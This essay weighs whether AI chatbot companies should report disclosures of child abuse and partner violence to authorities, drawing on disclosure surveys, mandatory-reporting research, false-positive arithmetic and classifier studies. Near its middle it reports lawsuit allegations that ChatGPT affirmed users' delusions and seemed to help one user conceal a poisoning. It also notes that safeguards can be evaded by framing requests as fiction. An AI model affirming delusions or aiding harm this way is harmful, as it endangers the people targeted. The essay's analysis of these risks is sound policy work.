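Children already tell AI systems about sexual abuse. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. They asked whether anyone had ever shared sexual images of them without consent, and whether an adult had ever asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images. About 15% had experienced at least one of these before turning 18. Those who had told someone could name more than one recipient:

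| Whom they told | All who told someone | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 65.7% | 44.8% | 76.6% |
| Parents | 43.3% | 61.3% | 33.7% |
| An AI system | 18.7% | 14.6% | 27.1% |
| Authorities, including teachers, doctors, police and helplines | 13.2% | 15.4% | 11.6% |

According to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, Australian research suggests that children may find it easier to tell a chatbot about sexual abuse than to tell a responsible adult. If the article means this study, that overstates the finding. The survey asked young people whom they had told, not whom they would rather tell, and more than twice as many had told a parent as had told an AI system. The lead of AI systems over authorities is also uncertain, because only 188 people had told anyone, so the percentages correspond to roughly 35 people who told an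 AI system and 25 who told authorities. The questions also covered only online abuse, and a girl who would ask a chatbot about a stranger's messages might not tell it about abuse by her father.

When researchers ask children whom they would turn to, children choose people. Australian Catholic University surveyed 3,417 Australians aged 10 to 18 about situations that put them at risk of sexual abuse. They were most likely to turn to their mother, then a friend, then their father, according to Medical Xpress' *Youth less likely to raise alarm in unsafe situations involving peers* (2023). Even before chatbots were common, professionals rarely heard about abuse. Bravehearts, an Australian organisation, cites a 2022 study in which 14% of Swedish students who had experienced sexual abuse had told a professional.

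The Australian figures on how many young people tell only an AI system contradict each other. Cubitt and colleagues found that just 18.9% of those who told an AI system also told a human. That would mean about 28 people had told only an AI system and around 44% of all those with such an experience had told no human, which fits the "more than two-in-five" in the study's conclusion. But its results chapter puts the share who told no human at 35.4%, barely more than the share who told neither a human nor an AI system. If that figure is right, nearly everyone who told an AI system also told a person. The difference is important because a chatbot's failure to report abuse does much more damage if no one else knows.

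### The case for telling and the case for keeping quiet

Suppose a 12-year-old boy tells a chatbot that his swimming coach touches him. He has told no one else. If the chatbot replies kindly but no one reports it, the coach can continue, with this boy and perhaps with others. An adult who responded the same way could face severe criticism and, in many places, prosecution. The chatbot's makers can hardly defend its failure to report by saying that the boy was only typing to a machine.

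But the boy might not have typed anything if he had known the chatbot would report him to the authorities. *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting duties in psychotherapy, describes this problem in India, where every adult must report child sexual abuse and adolescents conceal their need for sexual health services or counselling. It also cites American studies in which people who knew of the duty were less likely to disclose abuse or suicidal thoughts. These studies concern human professionals. Children might mind a chatbot's reports less, or they might mind them more if they chose a chatbot so they could talk without consequences.

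Whether a chatbot that reports abuse helps more children than one that never does depends on how many children reporting drives away and how often each chatbot gets help for those who confide in it. Suppose 100 abused children would confide in a chatbot that never reports, and it persuades 30 of them to go to an adult who helps. Suppose also that a chatbot that reports gets help for 40% of the children who still confide in it. It would help 36 children if reporting drove away 10, but only 20 if reporting drove away 50. The two chatbots would help the same number if 25 stayed away. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but anyone arguing for either policy needs some view of them.

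The 40% figure looks optimistic when users are anonymous. *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* examines conversations between October 2015 and July 2017 that led human counsellors to make a mandatory report. The service hides users' identities from the counsellors, which complicates reporting. Reporting is similarly complicated when a chatbot's user has given a false name.

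The company therefore shouldn't assume that reporting every disclosure protects the most children. A better starting point is a chatbot that tries hard to get the child to talk to a person, for example by offering to help him work out what to say to his mother. If he is in immediate danger and the company knows where he is, the case for a report is much stronger, because there may be no time to persuade him.

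### A teenager who asks for secrecy

A 15-year-old tells an AI assistant that a boy from another school assaulted her at a party. She asks about pregnancy and infections, and she wants the assistant to promise not to tell anyone. Some American states require a report of any sexual violence against a minor, whatever the circumstances, according to the study *It Would've Been So Beautiful If the Hospital Didn't Have to Tell the Police*. A report against her wishes takes control away from her again, just after the assault took away her control over what happens to her body.

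The assistant shouldn't make the promise, because the company might break it. It should tell her so plainly before she says more. Human professionals often fail to do this. The Australian review found that practitioners did not make clear to children and young people when they would have to report. McTavish and colleagues recommend that practitioners explain the limits of confidentiality and which situations could lead to a report. The assistant can then answer her medical questions, explain that some care is urgent, and ask whether there is an adult she trusts.

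Her wish for secrecy should count for a lot if she is safe tonight and understands the choice. It should count for less if the boy is her brother and she lives with him. A nine-year-old's wish should count for even less, particularly if the abuser told him to keep the secret.

### When the suspected abuser is a parent

Since a parent may be the abuser, an assistant that doesn't know who is hurting a child shouldn't simply tell her to talk to her parents. It should ask which adult she feels safe with, and offer a helpline if there isn't one. It should also warn her, before she types a name, that a parent may read the conversation later.

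The other parent is not always a safe choice either. If Sam and Robin had a daughter and Robin hit her, Sam might ask the girl to say nothing for fear of losing her to child protection services.

A report to child protection services is easiest to justify in a family like this, because parents normally make decisions for the child, and here one parent is the suspect and the other may be too frightened to act. But someone then has to talk to the girl away from both parents, which her school can arrange and an AI system in a kitchen speaker can't.

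## What reporting without consent does to adult victims of partner violence

Unlike a small child, an adult victim of partner violence normally makes her own decisions, and she has to live with what follows a report. Supporters of mandatory reporting still expect it to help her. It can bring the police to someone too frightened to call them, and it spares her from accusing her partner herself. Nordby and colleagues point out that it also creates a third-party record she may need later in court.

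Researchers have asked thousands of victims what they think of such reports, but they have asked only a few hundred what happened after one.

### How a report can make things worse

The most obvious danger is retaliation. Suppose a Californian doctor treats Sam's head injury and calls the police, as state law requires. Officers go to the home and question Robin, who can easily guess that Sam talked. If they make no arrest, they leave Sam alone with Robin, and even if they do, Robin may be back the next day. Rodriguez, a doctor who argues against reporting without consent, writes that as many as half of abusers threaten retaliation and more than 30% assault their partners during prosecution. Not every report leads to a prosecution, so these figures may overstate the risk after an ordinary report.

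A report by an AI company would carry the same risk and might add to it. Robin knows about the assistant in the kitchen and could search its history for what Sam said. Even if the company based its report only on Robin's own requests to the assistant, Robin might blame Sam.

A report can also cause a separation before the victim is ready. Researchers who study partner homicide have long treated separation as a dangerous time, and an interviewee in Women's eNews' *Better Treatment Sought for Domestic Violence Epidemic* (2003) says that abuse "always gets worse when the victim is trying to separate", though "always" is too strong. A victim who chooses when to leave can first save money and find somewhere to go. Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, surveyed people who had contacted the National Domestic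 Violence Hotline in the United States. One respondent feared that "my abuser would be arrested, and I wouldn't be prepared".

A victim can lose her home or her income if her abuser is arrested. One woman in the survey had no savings and lived on her husband's wages. About 3% of those who described their fears mentioned homelessness. Fewer feared that the authorities would deport them or their partner, and most of those who did were people of colour.

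The police may also arrest the victim. Officers who arrive after a fight hear two accounts, and the victim may have hit back. Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, questioned 86 victims in Norway, and 32 of them had at some time used physical violence against their partner. They averaged about three incidents in the last year of the relationship, while their partners averaged 51. An officer called to a single incident doesn't see that difference, and a chat in which Sam admits to throwing a plate could make Sam look like the abuser.

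Victims with children also risk losing them when someone reports the abuse. According to Lippy and colleagues, most American states count a child's exposure to partner violence as harm to the child, so a report about the mother's injuries can lead to a case about her parenting. They cite research on mothers who called the police to remove an abuser and then lost their children or had to plead guilty to neglect. One person in their own survey said the authorities had taken her children and "charged me with allowing domestic violence to happen to me".

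### What victims do when they expect a report

A duty to report can harm victims even when nobody makes a report, because some of them stop asking for help. The largest study of this, a survey by Lippy and colleagues, covered 2,462 adult victims who chose to answer questions online while waiting to chat with a hotline advocate over six weeks in spring 2015. About 35% had at some time not asked someone for help because they were afraid that person would have to report what they said. Among those who gave details, nearly 29% had avoided a relative or friend and 27.5% had avoided a doctor, therapist or other health professional. About 19% had turned to nobody at all.

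About 15% of the victims remembered a warning that the person they were talking to would have to report what they said. Of these victims, 61% changed what they told that person. About a third of those who changed their account withheld information or described what had happened inaccurately, and 23% stopped seeking help, either from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5% responded by telling everything to trigger a report.

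Warning a victim about when a chatbot's maker reports abuse is honest and lets her control what she discloses, but she may then leave out the very thing she needs help with. Only a policy of not reporting would avoid this, because the warning does so much harm only when a report is a real possibility.

Jordan and Pritchard (2018), in *Mandatory Reporting of Domestic Violence*, surveyed 388 women who had used domestic violence shelters in Kentucky. Almost two in five said they would have been less likely to contact a shelter if they had known that it would make a report. The figures for health care were higher, at about 64% for a doctor or nurse and 60% for a therapist or counsellor, according to Vølstad and colleagues. The women were answering about a hypothetical situation, and some might have gone anyway. But the survey included only women who had reached a shelter, so it missed any whom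 the law had kept away.

Victims also fear reports from people who have no duty to make them. Relatives and friends were the people victims in the hotline survey most often avoided. Lippy and colleagues suggest that this may reflect some states' laws requiring every adult to report child abuse, or confusion about who has to report what. In Norway, Volda University College's *Knowledge about Mandatory Reporting Among Individuals Subjected to Intimate Partner Violence* reports that only 18.6% of 86 victims said they understood the law, even though most had received at least some information about it.

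If victims misjudge a law that has been in force for years, they will probably misjudge an AI company's policy too. Even if a company called the police only about imminent threats to someone's life, many users would hear only that the chatbot can call the police. The policy could therefore deter far more people from talking about abuse than the company would ever report.

### What happened after a report

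In the hotline survey, 8.2% of victims said that someone they had asked for help had reported what they shared. Of the 168 who rated the result, 51.2% said the report had made their situation much worse and 1.8% said it had made it much better. Many said the police angered the abuser without stopping him. One victim's partner spent a night in jail and came home the next day. Another victim talked to an advocate in apparent confidence, and the advocate passed information to a prosecutor, who wanted a far harsher penalty than the victim did.

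The Norwegian study suggests the opposite. Vølstad and colleagues recruited 86 participants through shelters, police districts and a treatment service for violence between January 2022 and March 2023. Professionals had used the duty to report for 39 of them, and 64% of those 39 agreed they were better off overall. Some said the violence had stopped or they had got away. Others had received a restraining order or a personal alarm. About 42% also reported negative consequences, such as continuing threats, false accusations by the partner, or harm to their relationship with their children.

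Vølstad and colleagues also describe an earlier study in Kentucky by Antle and colleagues, who interviewed 24 people with experience of a report. Three quarters said they were better off, and one woman said she was worse off. The table compares the three results.

| Study | People who had experienced a report | Better off | Worse off | Neither, or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippy and colleagues, United States | 168 | 17% | 63% | 20% |
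| Antle and colleagues, Kentucky | 24 | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Vølstad and colleagues, Norway | 39 | 64% | 13% (disagreed that they were better off) | 23% |

Much of the difference may come from how the researchers recruited participants, because each sample leans towards the result it produced. Lippy and colleagues questioned people who were waiting to talk to a hotline, and someone whose partner had left for good after a report would have little reason to contact one. In the study by Vølstad and colleagues, 95% of participants were no longer in a violent relationship. The staff who invited them also knew what the study was about, and were unlikely to invite victims who had broken off contact after a bad experience.

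The laws also differ. Norwegian professionals can sometimes meet their duty without going to the police, so some of the 39 may have been describing a more flexible kind of help than an American report brings. About 69% also agreed that whoever received the report had followed it up thoroughly, and only 18% said the experience had weakened their trust in services in general. The Americans, by contrast, often described officers who came to the house and did nothing.

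The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence about reports without consent than it seems, because the published results combine three groups. Of the 39 people, 21 had agreed to what the professionals did, 12 had experienced the duty both with and without their consent, and six had experienced it only without their consent. The 25 people who were better off could all be among the 33 who had consented at least once. Lippy and colleagues did not ask about consent, so their figures may include some reports that the victim wanted.

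Professionals in Norway are supposed to act when violence is severe or persistent, but in the Norwegian study neither feature predicted whose cases they acted on. The only consistent predictor was the victim's own severe psychological aggression towards their partner. Victims who had been aggressive in this way had about five times the odds of having experienced a report, though the confidence interval was wide (1.6 to 15.7). Almost everyone in the sample had suffered severe violence, which made any effect of severity hard to detect. Professionals may also have seen mutual aggression as a sign of danger. But Vølstad and colleagues raise the possibility that professionals treat victims differently when they think the victims are unwilling to reduce the risk themselves.

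### Whether victims want a duty to report

Many victims favour mandatory reporting. Michael Rodriguez and his colleagues surveyed 1,218 women in 12 emergency departments in 1996 and published the results in 2001. The departments were in California and in Pennsylvania, which had no reporting law for partner violence. Of the 140 women whom a partner had physically or sexually abused in the year before the survey, 55.7% supported mandatory reporting to the police, 36.4% wanted doctors to report only with the patient's consent, and 7.9% wanted doctors never to report.

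Support for the duty to report was higher, at 70.7%, among women who had not experienced recent abuse. The odds of opposing it were about twice as high among women who had experienced recent abuse and among women who did not speak English, and about 1.5 times as high among women who were seeing or living with a partner. Opposition did not differ between women in California and Pennsylvania. Broadly, the groups most opposed were those with more to fear from a police visit.

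In the hotline survey, about 56% of transgender and gender non-conforming victims had avoided asking for help because it might lead to a report, compared with 37% of women and 22% of men. The 56% figure is rough because the survey included only 38 transgender and gender non-conforming people. White respondents in this group mostly feared that the police would arrest them rather than their partner. Race made no clear difference to whether victims avoided asking for help, but it did seem to affect what happened after a report. In the written answers, only white women described anything good about their contact with the police. Women of colour described retaliation, their own arrest or no change.

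Vatnar, Bjorkly and Leer-Salvesen (2019), in a review also titled *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, found 25 studies and concluded that victims generally supported such laws. They also complained that many researchers had presented the minority who opposed reporting as their main finding. The complaint seems partly justified, since Jordan and Pritchard stressed the two in five women who would have been less likely to contact a shelter, although only a small share of their sample opposed mandatory reporting outright. Lippy and colleagues write that they have witnessed and experienced harm from state interventions. The reviewers' own views matter too, since Vatnar also co-wrote the more favourable Norwegian study.

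But support for a law is weak evidence that a victim wants someone to report her own case. Coulter and Chez titled their 1997 paper "Domestic Violence Victims Support Mandatory Reporting: For Others". A woman may think that doctors should generally call the police, and still know that her own husband would punish her for it. The Rodriguez survey measured opinions about a policy, so someone deciding whether to report Sam's injury still needs to know about Sam's own wishes and situation.

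Volda University College's *Perpetrators of intimate partner violence and mandatory reporting laws* describes 41 people who had been violent to a partner and had voluntarily sought help. A small majority viewed Norway's mandatory reporting law positively, and the group's attitudes did not differ from those of victims. People who volunteer for treatment are probably among the least likely to retaliate, so this finding offers little reassurance to victims whose partners deny the violence.

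### What police action does

Studies of arrest are only indirect evidence about reporting, because most of them start after the police have arrived. A report may never reach an officer, or the officer may only talk to the couple. Even a legal duty to report may not get information to the police. Sachs, Peek and colleagues (1998), in *Failure of the Mandatory Domestic Violence Reporting Law*, examined how often the Los Angeles sheriff's department sent deputies to medical facilities for domestic violence after California's 1994 law, and found that the law failed to increase referrals.

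The most alarming evidence on arrest comes from an experiment in Milwaukee in the late 1980s. When officers had grounds to arrest someone for a less serious assault on a partner, they were randomly assigned to either arrest the suspect or only give a warning. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris traced the victims more than two decades later and reported in 2015 that those whose partners were arrested were more likely to have died, from any cause. The difference was concentrated among Black victims, and homicide explained little of it. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any survey, but nobody knows how an arrest would shorten a victim's life other than through homicide. Because the experiment compared arrest with a warning, it can't show whether victims would have been better off if no officer had come.

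Radha Iyengar found that partner homicides rose after American states adopted laws requiring the police to make an arrest, perhaps because victims stopped calling the police or because abusers retaliated. Yoo-Mi Chin and Scott Cunningham later classified the laws differently and did not confirm that mandatory arrest raised homicides. They linked fewer killings of spouses to laws that allow officers to arrest without a warrant but don't require it. Iyengar's result is therefore weak evidence against reporting.

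A British study by Sofia Amaral and colleagues found evidence that arrest deters further violence. They used emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands of England, where some officers make arrests much more readily than others. Chance largely determines which officer attends, so the researchers could compare similar cases with and without an arrest. Arrest led to fewer repeat calls over the following year. The researchers tested whether this was because victims had become too frightened to call, and concluded that the violence itself had fallen.

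The British result is the best evidence that police action can protect victims. It applies to cases where somebody had called for help and another officer might have made a different decision about whether to arrest. When an AI company reports a conversation, there may be no emergency in progress and nothing for an officer to see. A police visit could then alert the abuser without leading to the arrest that seems to have deterred abusers in the West Midlands.

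Victims' own accounts of the police are mostly negative. WSCADV's *National Survey* summarises a hotline survey of 637 women, more than half of whom said that calling the police would make things worse. One in four said they would not call in future. Goodmark's *Law Enforcement Experience Report* analyses a second hotline survey, from spring 2021, whose results the hotline announced under the title *Survivors of Domestic Violence Report Feeling Less Safe After Contacting Law Enforcement*. Presumably fewer people contact a hotline after the police have helped them than after the police have failed them, so these surveys can't show how often police action works.

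### The World Health Organization's advice

The World Health Organization's 2013 guidelines advise against requiring health workers to report partner violence to the police, mainly because mandatory reports would interfere with women's autonomy and decision-making, and because abused women do not seem to prefer them. The guidelines recommend that health workers instead offer to make a report if the woman wants one and knows her rights. The organisation rated the quality of the evidence as very poor.

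Vatnar and colleagues object that their review doesn't support this advice, since most victims in the better studies favoured a duty to report. That is a fair criticism of the claim about what abused women prefer, but it weakens the argument from autonomy much less. If 56 of every 100 abused women want a law that overrides refusals, the refusals of the other 44 still count, and those are the refusals the law would override. If doctors instead reported whenever a patient agreed, most of the 56 would get what they want for themselves.

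The guidelines are for health workers, but the same reasons apply at least as strongly to an AI company, which can't examine the victim or talk to her alone.

### When a victim can't freely refuse

Supporters of reporting reply that abusive partners often control a victim's phone, money and movements, and that a victim may refuse help because the abuser has made refusal the only safe answer. If Sam says no while Robin, the abuser, is standing in the doorway, the decision may really be Robin's, and respecting it would protect Robin's power over Sam.

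Professionals can also use respect for autonomy as an excuse for doing nothing. Vølstad and colleagues cite interviews with Norwegian child welfare workers who saw the child as their main responsibility and stressed that the adults were free to seek help for themselves and responsible for doing so. In Norwegian partner homicides between 1990 and 2020, 72% of cases involved earlier violence and 70% of the victims had been in contact with services, yet professionals seldom passed on what they knew about the risk. For 47 of the 86 victims in the Norwegian survey, no professional had ever acted on the duty, although 70% of these 47 had suffered severe physical assault.

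Some evidence supports this reply. When Vølstad and colleagues asked the 39 people with experience of the duty whether they wished that a professional had used it, 51% said yes and another 18% said "to some extent". The question is odd because a professional had already used the duty in their cases, but the answers suggest that few regretted it. Vølstad and colleagues also think that people may judge reporting differently while the violence is still going on, so a victim who refuses a report at the time may later be grateful for it.

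But the same facts fit the opposite explanation. In the emergency department survey, women who were seeing or living with a partner were more likely to oppose mandatory reporting. Their partners may have frightened them out of wanting help, and they may also have understood that they would be at home with those partners when the police left. No opinion survey can separate these explanations, and for many women both are probably true.

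Coercion also makes a report more dangerous. An abuser who checks the victim's phone every evening will notice sooner that something has changed, and he has more ways to punish her. Overriding a coerced refusal therefore won't necessarily help, but someone should try to speak to the victim in private, more than once if necessary, and find out what she is afraid of. Volda University College's *Exploring experiences with mandatory reporting of intimate partner violence* summarises interviews in which Norwegian professionals preferred to work with the victim before going to the police. The victims wanted someone to intervene but feared that the help would be inadequate.

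Given that fear, reporting against a victim's refusal is probably most defensible when someone's life is in immediate danger and whoever receives the report can keep protecting the victim after the first visit. A doctor who knows both the patient and the local police can sometimes judge whether these conditions are met, but a chatbot usually can't. It also can't tell from a typed "please don't tell anyone" whether the person has weighed the risks or is typing what her partner wants to see.

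### What nobody has measured

Research that recruits through services misses most victims. Malihi, Fanslow and colleagues (2021), in *Factors influencing help-seeking by those who have experienced intimate partner violence*, interviewed randomly chosen people in New Zealand and found 1,373 who had experienced partner violence. Only 27% of them had sought help from a formal source such as the police, a doctor or a counsellor. The share was 61.5% among those who reported harm to both their physical and mental health, and 9% among those who reported harm to neither. Studies of shelter residents therefore describe the worst cases much better than more typical ones. A chatbot may hear from people who haven't told any service about the abuse, and nobody knows how a report would affect them.

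The research also lacks trials that randomly assign some cases to a report and others to an offer of help. Of the 25 studies that Vatnar and colleagues reviewed, 23 looked at a group at a single point in time, and the other two compared results before and after training for professionals. A randomised trial would be hard to justify if either choice might get someone killed. Researchers could instead follow victims before and after a state changes its law, and record injuries and deaths as well as opinions.

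All the reports in these studies came from people, most of them professionals or others whom the victim had asked for help. A report from an AI company would come from a stranger, and the victim might not know about it until the police arrived. She might find it easier to avoid retaliation if she could truthfully say she hadn't called anyone, or she might have no time to prepare. To find out which is more common, a company that already reports to the police would have to contact victims afterwards, and the abuser could be the first to see a message asking about the report.

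## How often an AI system's suspicion would be wrong

An AI system with millions of users would suspect abuse in many homes where there is no victim for a report to protect. This would happen even if its error rate were low, because most users aren't being abused, and a small percentage of so many people is still a large number.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has one million users and runs software that flags anyone who seems to be living with abuse. Assume that 0.5% of users are living with abuse (the base rate), and that the software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

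Suppose a company's software screens 1 million users, 5,000 of whom are living with abuse, and flags 4,500 of those 5,000. It also flags 2% of the other 995,000, which is 19,900 people. Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 18%. If the company reported every flag to the police, more than four in five reports would be mistaken.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

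| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| The software catches every real case | 5,000 | 19,900 | 20% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 2% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| Abuse is present for 5% of users | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |

If q is the base rate, s the share of real cases caught and f the wrong-flag rate, the positive predictive value is qs / (qs + (1 − q)f). When abuse is rare, catching more real cases barely improves this value, which depends almost entirely on f. For half of its flags to be correct, the software in the example could flag at most about 0.45% of the users who aren't being abused.

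The base rate of 0.5% is much lower than the share of women worldwide who experience physical or sexual violence in their lifetime, about one in three, because a report is meant to stop violence that is still going on. A company could raise the base rate by examining only conversations about relationships, but it would then miss Sam, who asked only about a head injury.

The meaning of a company's error rate depends on whether it counts conversations or users. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and each user has 20 conversations in a year. If the errors are independent, about 2% of the users without abuse at home will be wrongly flagged at least once, which is again roughly 19,900 people. In practice fewer users would be wrongly flagged, because the errors would cluster. A crime novelist might set off the software every week, while a man who only asks for recipes never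 would.

Human review helps if the reviewer can get information the software didn't have. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 4,050 correct flags and 1,990 wrong ones, which raises the positive predictive value to 67%. If the reviewers read the same misleading conversation and dismiss only half of the wrong flags, the value rises to 29%. Reviewing 24,400 flags at ten minutes each would also take about 4,000 hours. Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor quoted by The AZB, thinks developers could help prevent violence by notifying the police, but warns that reporting every suspicious message could overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

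### Four models, the same posts

Language models differ widely in what they classify as partner violence. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* used 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, each about two people whom the researchers could identify as victim and perpetrator. They made four versions of each post, changing only the genders of the two people, and asked four models whether partner violence was present. The models could answer yes, no or unclear. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

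| Model | Female victim, female partner | Female victim, male partner | Male victim, female partner | Male victim, male partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT model | 14.8% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% |

Nobody had established which posts really described partner violence, so these figures are not error rates. But the disagreement shows that some of the models must be making many errors. With two women, Llama flagged 40.1% of the posts and the GPT model flagged 14.8%. If Llama's answers were all correct, the GPT model missed at least 63% of the real cases, counting "unclear" as a miss. If the GPT model's answers were all correct, Llama wrongly flagged at least 30% of the posts without partner violence. The true rate may be between the two, with both models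 making mistakes.

The 2% in the worked example therefore looks optimistic for conversations about troubled relationships. It may be more realistic across all of a chatbot's users, because most people ask about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheet formulas, where few models would suspect partner violence.

Gender also affected the answers. When the victim was a man, all four models were less likely to answer yes if the partner was a woman than if the partner was a man. The odds of a yes fell by roughly half for the GPT model and by 17% to 25% for the others. A shared assistant could therefore reach a different conclusion about Robin and Sam depending on whether Sam is a man or a woman, even if every request stayed the same. This casts doubt on the earlier hope that software would apply one standard to every family.

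The study has some weaknesses. Gemini's published rates for two women and for two men are identical in all ten categories tested. This is unlikely for a model set to vary its answers from run to run, so its data may contain a mistake. Because of this variation, a model might also give a different answer about the same post the next day. The researchers suggest comparing the models with expert judgements. That would be a real improvement, but experts reading a Reddit post wouldn't know what actually happened in the home.

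### How conversations mislead

A chatbot usually gets only one person's account. A woman who writes that her husband "won't let me see my friends" may be describing years of control or an argument about one weekend. The chatbot can ask for more detail, but that also comes from her.

An AI system can mistake past abuse for current abuse. A woman writing down a memory from 30 years ago, for example, might use the present tense to describe her father hitting her. If he has since died, a report to child protection services would make no sense. But if he now looks after his grandchildren, the old abuse may matter a great deal, so the system can't ignore abuse just because it happened long ago.

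Fiction can lead an AI system to suspect innocent users or miss real abuse. A novelist who asks for help with a scene in which a man locks his wife in the cellar has done nothing wrong. But Matthew Trail, a legal scholar at Goethe University in Germany, told The AZB's source that users can get around safeguards by disguising a request as fiction. If the software disregards everything labelled as a story, abusers will quickly learn to label their requests that way. Some victims may also describe their own lives as something that happened to a character or a friend, because they aren't ready to say it happened to them.

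Jokes are probably easier for an AI system to recognize than sarcasm between people who know each other well. A good language model won't mistake "my wife will kill me if I buy another guitar" for a threat. Sarcasm is particularly hard to recognize if the assistant picks up only half of the exchange from across the kitchen.

The most dangerous error may come from a user who sincerely believes something false about a partner. In November 2026, a North Carolina man named James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. He claims the chatbot affirmed her "worst unfounded fears" and invented new reasons to fear him (CBS News, *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*). These included delusions that he was abusive, according to Berg (2026) in *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

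According to the lawsuit, she also presented her questions about oleander, a poisonous plant, as self-protection, telling ChatGPT that her husband might feed her the leaves. She apparently asked whether oleander would show up in an autopsy, and in a screenshot in the complaint, the chatbot answers that she was asking "for exactly the right reason", according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

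These allegations are unproven. Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Her husband's lawyers wrote the lawsuit, so its readers have only his side, much as a chatbot talking to her would have only hers. If the allegations are true, software designed to detect victims might well have flagged the wife as one, and a report based on her account would have named the man she was poisoning as the abuser. OpenAI has said it banned the user and gave information to the police for their investigation.

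A killing in Connecticut raises the same problem. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother and then killed himself. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Someone who read only his side could have concluded that his mother was a danger to him. A visit to the house might still have helped if the visitor had noticed who was in danger, but a report that presents the wrong person as the abuser makes the visitor less likely to notice.

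In both cases, the alleged replies also helped create the evidence. If a chatbot agrees that a husband is probably spying, the user may come back with more suspicions and describe them more confidently. Software that counts those messages as further signs of abuse is partly counting the chatbot's opinion. A company that wants to detect abuse should give more weight to what a user said before the chatbot offered an interpretation.

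### What happened with images of children

The closest large-scale record of machine-generated suspicion comes from scanning for sexual images of children. Since 2009, companies have been able to check uploaded pictures against digital codes made from known abuse images. In 2018 Google added an AI tool that looks for abuse images not yet catalogued. American companies that find such material must by law report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police.

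In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked them to send pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed up the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which calls him Mark, explains that a human moderator would have checked the flag before Google closed his account and reported him. Police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach Mark to tell him, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with his Google account.

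Google refused to give the account back even after Mark sent it the police report. It told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that they had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably of his wife and son one morning. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that weekend. The police cleared him and he, too, lost his account.

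The human reviewer didn't prevent the mistake because the picture didn't show the decisive facts. The moderator apparently couldn't see the messages to the doctor, or didn't look at them, though a detective could. A reviewer at an AI company would have the same difficulty with Sam's question about a blow to the head. The clearinghouse said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, a count that included the two boys. If a company measures its success by the number of reports it sends, mistaken reports will make it look more successful.

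Police figures from Ireland and Germany measure different things, but they give a better idea of how common such errors are than two individual cases can.

| Country and year | Reports received from the clearinghouse | Judged to show abuse material or to be relevant to a crime | Acted on or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 (20%) | 409 (10%) |
| Germany, 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 (50%) | No figure |
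| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 (52%) | About 16,000 (8%) |
| Germany, 2025 | No figure | More than 100,000 | No figure |

The Irish numbers come from *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022), by ICCL, a civil liberties organisation that had questioned the police. Officers classified 471 of the reports, about 11%, as not being child abuse material. Some showed children playing on a beach. The other categories are harder to interpret. Officers couldn't determine the person's age in 506 cases, put 606 "below the threshold" without defining the threshold, and couldn't make progress with the internet addresses in 940. The police kept the email addresses and screen names of the people concerned even when the images were innocent.

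The 80% of Irish reports outside the abuse category were therefore not all false. Of the reports marked as either abuse material (852) or something else (471), about 64% were correct, but there is no reason to expect the undecided reports to divide the same way.

In both 2023 and 2024, about half of the reports in the German figures concerned something potentially criminal under German law. An image can fail this test because it is harmless or because American and German law differ on what is illegal. The 2024 total is from *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), published by the interior ministry (BMI), the federal police (BKA) and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM). The 2023 share combines a count of relevant reports from the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament, with a total from a police chart published by Landkreis Amberg-Sulzbach,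 a Bavarian district.

Germany's federal police passed cases to the state authorities only about 16,000 times in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case may combine several reports, so the share of reports that were useless may be below 92%. A relevant report may also lead to someone other than a predatory adult. BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* notes that minors made up about half of the suspects in offences involving such images in 2025, often because they had filmed themselves or forwarded something without thinking.

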